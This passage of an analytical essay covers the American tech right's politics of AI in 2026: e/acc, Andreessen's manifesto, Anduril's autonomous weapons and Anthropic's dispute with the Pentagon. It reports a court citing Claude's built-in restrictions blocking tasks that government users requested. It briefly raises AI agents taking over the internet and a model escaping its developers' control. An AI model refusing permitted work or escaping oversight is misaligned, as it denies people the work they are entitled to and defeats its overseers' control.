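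This is the minimum amount of energy a process must dissipate, and it does not imply that dissipating more makes a process likelier. A forest fire, for example, releases a great deal of heat without producing anything intelligent. England later proposed a bolder idea, dissipative adaptation, in which matter driven by an outside source of energy can drift into arrangements that were good at absorbing that energy. But in his 2015 account, the odds of one outcome over another also depend on the energy of each final state and how easily the system can reach it. Jezos and bayeslord leave out these conditions when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures more energy.

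Even if a law of this kind were correct, it would not establish what anyone should do. A reader illustrated this in a comment under the post with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The appeal to nature would also justify slowing AI down, because regulators are made of matter too, and their actions are as much the will of the universe as Verdon's.

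To welcome the replacement of humans by machines, Jezos and bayeslord must also assume that the machines would be conscious. If the machines had no experiences, a vast civilisation of them might contain nothing of value. In their post, they dismiss this worry by claiming that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but they give no evidence that consciousness is such an advantage.

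The best defence of e/acc doesn't depend on most of its physics. It holds that officials understand a complicated economy poorly and that a single authority imposes its mistakes on everyone, whereas competing firms try many things and the failures disappear. The post supports this with Fisher's theorem from population genetics, which says that average fitness rises faster when individuals vary more in fitness. The founders also deny that they are careless. Bayeslord called work on aligning AI with human welfare "reliability engineering" and said it was valuable, but he did not want fear to direct technology. Palantir co-founder Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon on his podcast, presents the movement as an antidote to decades of dystopian science fiction. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomes its libertarianism and its hopes for space, neither of which depends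 on England's inequality.

The argument about competition is strong for ordinary products, but it depends on society surviving its failures and learning from them. People who worry about losing control of AI think society might not survive even one such failure. In that case, variety could make matters worse, because the least careful developer would set the level of risk for everyone.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted much of the optimism and tried to answer this problem. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he proposed "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for "defensive". He thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, so people should favour technologies that make defence easier than attack. His examples included vaccines, better indoor air filtering, secure software and tools that help people check claims online.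 Such technologies would reduce danger without giving one government control over everyone's computers, which e/acc supporters and Thiel both fear. The approach works less well if AI advances faster than the defences. Buterin saw this, and in January 2025 he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

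### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen acknowledged his debt to e/acc in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto," published in October 2023. He listed Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets. Land expected the machine to discard humanity, and Verdon was willing to see intelligence become non-biological, but Andreessen insisted that "all the machines work for us."

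In the manifesto, Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. This hope is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his lack of concern about danger, because a machine able to solve almost any problem could also help someone build a weapon.

Andreessen then argues that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventable deaths caused by holding AI back are "a form of murder". The first claim is probably true if AI will save many lives, and advocates of a pause should take those deaths into account. The murder charge settles very little, because a reckless release that killed people would be at least as culpable. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent one in ten of those deaths, a year's delay would result in six million deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill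 more than eight billion people, so the delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.07 percentage points. The dispute is really about whether delay would reduce that chance. Andreessen might answer that it would not, but the manifesto does not argue for this.

He says that AI makes workers more productive, which raises wages and demand and so creates more work. That happens when a machine helps a worker, but wages in a job can fall when a machine can do the whole job more cheaply.

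Andreessen also puts "existential risk" on a list of ideas that he says have demoralised society for six decades, together with sustainability and tech ethics. He argues against it in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", where he calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is mathematics and code, with no evolved drives. But a system could do great harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. In the same essay he accuses some executives who ask for AI rules of seeking regulatory capture, a charge that became much more important in Washington than any argument about entropy.

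### Why a16z backed Trump

When Andreessen and Ben Horowitz explained their support for Trump in July 2024, they spoke mainly about policies that affected their firm, a16z. President Biden had proposed a minimum tax on households worth more than $100 million, which would count gains on unsold shares as income. Andreessen thought this would ruin start-ups, since founders can be rich on paper but have little cash. He and Horowitz also objected to the government's lawsuits against cryptocurrency companies and to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.

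In late 2024, Andreessen gave AI a larger part in the story. He said Biden officials had told him and Horowitz in a meeting that the government would let only a few large companies build advanced AI, and that the two of them decided to endorse Trump afterward. Former Biden officials have disputed his account. He gave it after Trump had won, and it made both him and the new administration look good, so it deserves less weight than what he said in July.

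The evidence better supports the rival explanation that taxes, crypto rules and AI rules mattered more than philosophy. Trump's promises of high tariffs and less immigration should have troubled a firm devoted to the fastest possible growth, but neither deterred a16z. The firm gave tens of millions of dollars to Fairshake, a super PAC for the crypto industry, far more than its founders gave to Trump's side. Horowitz also announced in October 2024 that he would donate to Kamala Harris, a friend, which a convert to a new political creed would be unlikely to do. Philosophy may still have helped, since the manifesto let the partners describe a tax dispute as a defence of civilisation, and Andreessen may well believe it was both.

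In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments that supports candidates of both parties who oppose strict AI rules. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks has also endorsed a midterm operation of more than $100 million that promotes Trump's AI agenda and punishes candidates who want tougher regulation.

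### Sacks and the alarm over Mythos

Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, was Trump's adviser on AI and crypto until March 2026. Basu sums up his agenda as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him complaining that a "doomer industrial complex" used fear to capture regulation.

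Sacks and Trump's policy has few links to e/acc beyond the label "accelerationist", which journalists use for it. Sacks argues from national rivalry and business costs, while Verdon and bayeslord argue from thermodynamics and have no particular loyalty to any country, or even to the human species. Their post mentions the Chinese Communist Party only as an example of top-down control. The better-documented route into government is through a16z's staff and partners. Sriram Krishnan, who with Sacks was a main architect of the AI agenda, came from the firm, and Andreessen now sits on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. These ties show that a16z had access, but not that anyone in the White House had adopted e/acc.

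Anthropic's Mythos model strained Sacks's agenda in the spring of 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic restricted access to it, and the White House then stopped the company from giving it to more firms. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific legal authority for this. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the result an "informal, highly improvised" kind of licensing.

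Officials then drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, recounts how the order fell apart on May 21, while executives were travelling to the signing. Sacks, who had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the plan, called Trump to warn that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who were building rival models, also called Trump.

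Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured a shorter testing window and kept the system voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the May draft "nearly identical", so the shorter window may have been Sacks's main gain. The measure in dispute was narrow in any case, because the order defines the models it covers by their hacking ability. A model that was hard to control but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

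About a week after Sacks's victory, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as effectively a licensing regime. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks recalls that Trump had chosen a pro-innovation strategy a year before and warns, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." His need to give this warning suggests that the government was not accelerationist.

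### Opposition on the right

Populist conservatives had been fighting Sacks's agenda for months. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) takes its title from a January description of the struggle over AI policy by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. In May Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn also cites a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models for safety before release and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, commissioned the poll, so the exact figures call for some caution, but Kahn notes that other polls also find most Republicans fearful of AI's effect on jobs.

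The two sides met in Dallas on September 9, at an event held by a group called Forum for the new American right. Lonsdale, Verdon's former podcast host, appeared with Joe Allen, a writer on transhumanism who works with Bannon. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, quotes Allen describing a data centre as an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. The image presents AI risk as a border problem, a subject that already angers populist audiences. This opposition is far from that of the AI safety researchers whom e/acc was founded to mock. Allen's audience wants to protect workers, families and religion, and might dislike a perfectly safe AI almost as much as an unsafe one.

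### "The whole thing is a hoax"

That same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, publicly warned that AI threatened humanity. Amodei then called for a slowdown on September 12, warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, count Musk among the supporters. Less than four months earlier, he had helped stop an order on voluntary testing.

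Trump replied on September 14 by phoning Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," Trump told the crowd over speakerphone. "The whole thing is a hoax." The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump also called the effort to slow AI politically motivated or a Chinese scheme. Vance was also suspicious of the companies' motives.

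Huang, whose company earns more when AI grows faster, was more careful than the president. He rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science" but praised Coxon's courage and said that companies should pause if they felt out of control, according to Scribner's *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026). Trump's officials also took the risks more seriously than he did. They had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, Hindustan Times reports in *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

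By early October Trump had created a "super intelligence" task force and made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI czar. One of the task force's chairs is Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office and a former managing partner of a16z. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the camps that have to be reconciled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, favour some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that slows development. In May, TechCentral.ie had placed Michael among the hawks who wanted tighter restrictions on Mythos. These positions are compatible, since the US can keep a model away from China without slowing work on the next one.

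Kupor told Curi that fixed rules might quickly become obsolete and that different agencies might end up regulating AI in their own fields. He and other officials favour outside audits that report to company boards, because directors who ignored a warning could face trouble under securities law. The Commerce Department has continued the voluntary reviews and has used them on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The task force has 120 days, until early 2027, to finish its work. It was halfway through when *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported at the start of December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits.

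## American Dynamism and the defence-technology companies

E/acc had no loyalty to any country, but a16z also runs an openly patriotic programme called American Dynamism, which invests in companies that serve the national interest. It gave Silicon Valley investors a reason to work with the government, especially the military.

### The state as customer

Katherine Boyle, a partner at a16z, set out the idea in *Building American Dynamism* (2022). She starts from *The Decadent Society* by the columnist Ross Douthat, which describes failing institutions, economic and technological stagnation, low birth rates and a derivative culture. Boyle agrees that institutions are failing, citing the withdrawal from Afghanistan. But she thinks the "stagnationists" are wrong about technology, which she calls the only part of the economy that has stayed dynamic over the past 25 years. Thiel exempts computing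 from his stagnation thesis, so he and Boyle differ mainly over how far software has begun to remake rockets, weapons and trucks.

Boyle argues that start-ups can now do work that the state does badly. Venture capitalists watch results more closely than officials do, because their pay depends on the outcome. Young people who would once have entered public service now join start-ups instead, leaving behind an ageing bureaucracy. Government departments, starting with defence, have noticed that their software is decades old and have become more willing to buy from new companies.

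To show the effect of incentives, Boyle compares the roughly $1 trillion that went into American venture-backed companies over two decades with the $6 trillion spent on the War on Terror and Afghanistan. The comparison is weak because investors can ignore problems with no profitable solution, while a government must defend the country whether or not it pays. Several of the successes she cites also depended on the state. Federal scientists helped develop Moderna's vaccine and the government bought it in bulk, and a NASA contract rescued SpaceX when it was nearly bankrupt in 2008. She praises Ryan Petersen, the founder of the freight company Flexport, for touring the congested port of Long Beach by boat in 2021 and tweeting remedies. His best-known proposal, to stack containers higher, worked only because the city relaxed a rule.

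The firm defines the national interest broadly. In *Investing in American Dynamism*, Ulevitch and Boyle (2022) list aerospace, defence, education, housing, transport, public safety, supply chains, industrials and manufacturing, and say the list is not exhaustive. Defence soon became the most prominent. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after Boyle's essay appeared. In an interview posted by a16z (2026), she discussed how the war changed attitudes in Silicon Valley, where people had been stunned to hear investors say "America" out loud.

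Ulevitch and Boyle (2025), in *From Thesis to Meme to Fund*, put Andreessen Horowitz's dedicated American Dynamism fund at $600 million. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, announced another $1.176 billion, which Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) lists as the programme's second fund. That was about 8 percent of the money the firm had just raised, and less than the $1.7 billion it set aside for apps.

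In 2009 Thiel wanted to build places beyond the state's reach, whereas Boyle's companies sell to the state. She observes that in these industries the government is "either a customer or competitor", and sometimes both. A company that depends on defence contracts has little reason to want a small government. Palantir was already selling to the state by 2009, so Thiel's business was closer to American Dynamism than his essay was. Boyle shares his low opinion of public institutions. She writes approvingly that start-ups have begun "usurping the responsibilities of governments", though voters cannot remove a contractor as they can a government that fails them.

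### Palmer Luckey and Anduril

Boyle's examples include Anduril, a weapons company in which a16z had already invested. Its best-known founder, Palmer Luckey, started the virtual-reality company Oculus as a teenager and sold it to Facebook in 2014 for about $2 billion. In September 2016 the Daily Beast revealed that he had given money to Nimble America, a group that mocked Hillary Clinton with online memes and a billboard. He left Facebook the following March.

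Luckey says Facebook fired him for supporting Trump. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that Luckey's political views were not the reason. Later that year the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook executives had pressed Luckey to declare public support for Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate, and that he had negotiated a payout of at least $100 million. This report makes it hard to believe that politics played no part. Facebook may also have had other reasons, since a jury had ruled against Oculus and Luckey in an expensive lawsuit two months before he left. In any case, the dismissal cannot explain his support for Trump, which came first.

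Luckey founded Anduril in 2017 with Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen. Stephens, Schimpf and Grimm had worked at Palantir, and Stephens was a partner at Thiel's Founders Fund, which backed the company from the start. Anduril therefore has ties to Thiel through its funding and three of its founders' careers, although this does not mean that Luckey took his opinions from Thiel.

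Anduril's main product is Lattice, software that collects data from cameras, radar and drones, identifies objects such as trucks or missiles, and shows them on one map. An operator can then give a group of machines a task instead of steering each one. Anduril first sold Lattice with surveillance towers for the US-Mexico border and later built it into drones, submarines and air defences.

Anduril is also paid differently from a traditional defence contractor. Under a traditional "cost-plus" contract, the government covers a manufacturer's costs and adds a fee, which gives the manufacturer little reason to save money. Anduril usually develops a product with its investors' money before offering it for sale, so the company bears the loss if the military does not buy. In 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build prototypes of uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters. In early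 2025 it took over Microsoft's Army headset programme, worth up to $22 billion. Investors valued Anduril at $30.5 billion that June, when Founders Fund put in another $1 billion.

### The case for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by a person. Pentagon rules issued in 2023 do not ban such weapons but require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

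Luckey argues that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons would make war less likely. In a 2025 TED talk he imagined a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which America runs out of its best munitions within days, because it has relied on small numbers of expensive ships, aircraft and missiles. The cheap weapons would be easier to replace, and one person could direct many of them. If China expected to face them, it might decide not to invade.

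Luckey's argument about precision compares autonomous weapons with landmines, which armies already use and which cannot tell a school bus from a tank. He sees no moral advantage in keeping a weapon stupid. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks autonomy is wrong in itself, but landmines are a low standard, since most countries have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines because they kill indiscriminately. The harder comparison is with a modern weapon whose operator checks each target. An autonomous weapon's advantage over that depends on how often it makes mistakes in real combat.

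Automated systems have made such mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that drone boats running Lattice had failed during a Navy exercise, and that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using one of Anduril's attack drones because it crashed and missed its targets. Anduril said failures are a normal part of rapid testing. That is reasonable for a prototype, but the people near a weapon's target have not agreed to take part in a test. Software errors can also spread further than human ones, since every copy may make the same mistake at once.

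The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon, because the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Supporters of these weapons answer that the officer who deploys one is responsible, as with artillery. That answer is convincing when the officer knows roughly what the weapon will do, but less so as the software takes on more of the judgment.

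The risk of escalation is the most direct challenge to Luckey's claim about deterrence. Autonomous weapons can respond to one another faster than leaders can find out what is happening. Researchers at the RAND Corporation ran a war game in which American and Chinese forces relied on autonomous systems, and concluded that their speed could lead to unintended escalation. One game is limited evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. The same weapons could discourage a planned invasion and make an accidental war more likely, so whether they reduce the overall danger depends on which is the greater threat.

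Luckey's last argument is that elected leaders should set the limits. In *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), he says that a defence company that goes beyond those limits wants a "corporatocracy". He gives the example of Google, which withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees protested.

### *The Technological Republic*

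Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska also criticise this reluctance in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They argue that Silicon Valley grew out of military research and public money, then forgot this debt and put its talent into photo-sharing, advertising and food delivery. In their view, software will decide military power in this century, and engineers have a duty to help build that software.

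Boyle is confident that investors will find the important problems once the government becomes a better customer. Karp and Zamiska doubt that the market will do so on its own, because it rewarded the trivial apps. They blame a culture in which educated people hesitate to defend any national identity or shared idea of the good life, and they want a collective national project. Their position is even further from Thiel's 2009 essay than Boyle's is, although Thiel and Karp co-founded Palantir. It is closer to "The Straussian Moment", in which Thiel worried that the West had stopped asking what it believed in.

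Karp and Zamiska explain why the nation needs a shared purpose much more clearly than they explain what that purpose should be or what happens to citizens who disagree. The only part of the project they describe in detail is building software for the military, which is also what Palantir sells. This commercial interest does not refute their argument, but a duty to the nation is broader than a duty to supply its armed forces with whatever they request.

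### Anthropic as a "supply chain risk"

A dispute in 2026 tested how far that duty goes. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes". A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had refused.

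Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a somewhat different account. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Republic, that the argument grew out of plans for the Golden Dome missile shield. He also said Anthropic's limits were an irrational obstacle to giving swarms of armed drones more autonomy. The Pentagon was therefore interested in at least some of the uses Anthropic wanted to restrict.

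In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei said a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and did not object to military AI in general. Anthropic objected to full autonomy on practical grounds, and Law & Crime quotes the company's position that Claude "cannot safely or reliably be used" for autonomous lethal warfare.

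When the deadline passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a post reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Jacob_Peacock, 2026), Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He also attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", the movement that e/acc had set out to mock. Opponents of AI regulation were by then commonly using the term as an insult, so his use of it does not show that he had read any e/acc.

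In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey supported the label and said he would have gone further. He argued that if every supplier set its own terms, officers would have to check each operation against five companies' different sets of rules. This is a serious practical objection. But Luckey also said that somebody more tactful could probably have won equivalent terms, and OpenAI, which quickly signed its own deal, says its contract contains the same safeguards. If that is right, the Pentagon could accept such limits, and its dispute with Anthropic was partly about how the company negotiated.

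Luckey's point about democracy is less persuasive here. A company that declines a contract term does not control foreign policy if the government can buy from a competitor, and the Pentagon soon did. His argument would be stronger if one company had the only adequate model, or if a supplier could switch off software during an operation. In June Trump addressed the second possibility with an order that bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed and tells officials to update the directive on autonomous weapons (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*).

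Some of the tech right sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, published a letter arguing that these powers exist to keep out companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow. It also filed a brief for Anthropic with Dean Ball and others, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued on The a16z Show (*Ben Thompson*, 2026) that governments with guns will eventually assert control over any technology they consider strategic. Thompson does not speak for a16z, and his prediction could be correct even if the government was wrong to use its power this way. Andreessen had complained about Biden's AI policy, so a government blacklist of an American developer should have worried him too.

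The case went to two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but blocked the wider campaign, in which the government had told other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and forbidden military contractors to do even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

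A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks government users requested. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

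The majority had some evidence that Claude was unreliable for the Pentagon's purposes. This was a good reason to stop using it, but a weaker reason to apply a label designed to stop sabotage. In Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump's 'Messy Public Breakup'* (2026), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security also pointed out that calling Anthropic a security risk is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's use of its tools in operations in Iran.

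On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the label keeps Claude out of the department's systems. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, so a victory might come too late to matter commercially.

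### Vance's appeal to both camps

A year before this dispute, in March 2025, Vance tried to reconcile the tech right with the populists in a speech at a16z's American Dynamism Summit. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* describes the speech as an attempt to bring together the followers of Elon Musk and Steve Bannon. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and said Andreessen's manifesto had moved him very much. These remarks are direct evidence of his sympathy, though he made them as a guest of Andreessen's firm.

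He argued that reliance on cheap labour harms both workers and inventors. Rich countries believed they could design products at home and make them abroad, but the countries that did the manufacturing also learned to design. Cheap labour, whether from foreign factories or immigration, became a "drug" that let companies avoid innovating. He said tariffs and tighter borders would force companies to innovate, and better technology would raise wages.

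Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. In 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought in hundreds of thousands of seasonal farm workers from Mexico. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that farmers responded by adopting machines and changing crops, much as Vance would expect. But they found no rise in the wages of American farm workers, whom the policy was supposed to protect.

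Vance's other examples are weaker. He blamed imported labour for stagnant productivity in Canada and Britain, but the United States has also had high immigration and its productivity has grown faster than theirs. He also contrasted the five or so commercial ships America builds each year with the three its yards launched every two days in the Second World War. But since 1920 the law has required ships that carry goods between American ports to be built in America, and that protection from cheap foreign labour has not made the yards innovative.

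Vance also pointed to cash machines, which did not wipe out bank tellers as many people had feared. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. But a technology can help workers for decades before a later one replaces them. The number of tellers has fallen steeply since about 2010, as customers began to bank by phone.

AI makes the alliance harder to maintain. If companies use cheap labour like a drug, they will also use software that costs less than any foreign worker. Vance seemed aware of the problem. He recalled a dinner where a technology executive said "fully immersive gaming" would replace the sense of purpose people get from work, and Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave. Vance rejected that answer but relied on the hope that AI would make workers more productive.

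The alliance is stronger on reindustrialisation than on immigration. Companies such as Anduril need American factories and skilled machinists, but technology companies also recruit engineers from around the world, and Boyle's essay praises America as a country that people want to immigrate to. Vance mostly avoided the disagreement over immigration by talking about cheap labour, a term that doesn't cover well-paid engineers.

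### China as the main danger

Vance admitted at the summit that AI carries risks, but argued that China would obviously use it against its rivals, so America must be "tech-forward". Michael wanted a reliable partner on autonomy for the same reason. Karp had already made the argument in a 2023 newspaper essay, where he compared AI weapons to the atomic bomb. He accepted that the technology was dangerous but said that America's adversaries would not pause to debate it.

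This part of the tech right believes that the worst outcome is China getting the most powerful AI first, and that safety rules are dangerous if they slow America down. Whereas Andreessen considers fear of AI a category error, Karp takes the danger seriously but concludes that America should keep building AI rather than pause.

People who worry about China can still disagree about how the government should treat companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Amodei also wants democracies to have strong military AI. Duffy argues in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the blacklisting put America's competitive edge at risk while Chinese rivals were advancing quickly. A government that fears falling behind China has reason to be careful about punishing one of its leading AI developers.

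Karp's comparison with the atomic bomb is as good an argument for talks with Beijing as for a faster weapons programme. The United States and the Soviet Union built enormous arsenals, but from 1963 they also signed treaties that limited testing and later the weapons themselves, because both feared an accident or an uncontrolled arms race as well as each other.

Military strength also offers little protection against losing control of AI, which worries many AI researchers. Autonomous drones might deter China from attacking Taiwan, but they would not help if an American or Chinese model escaped its developers' control. A country hurrying to beat its rival has less time to test for that risk.
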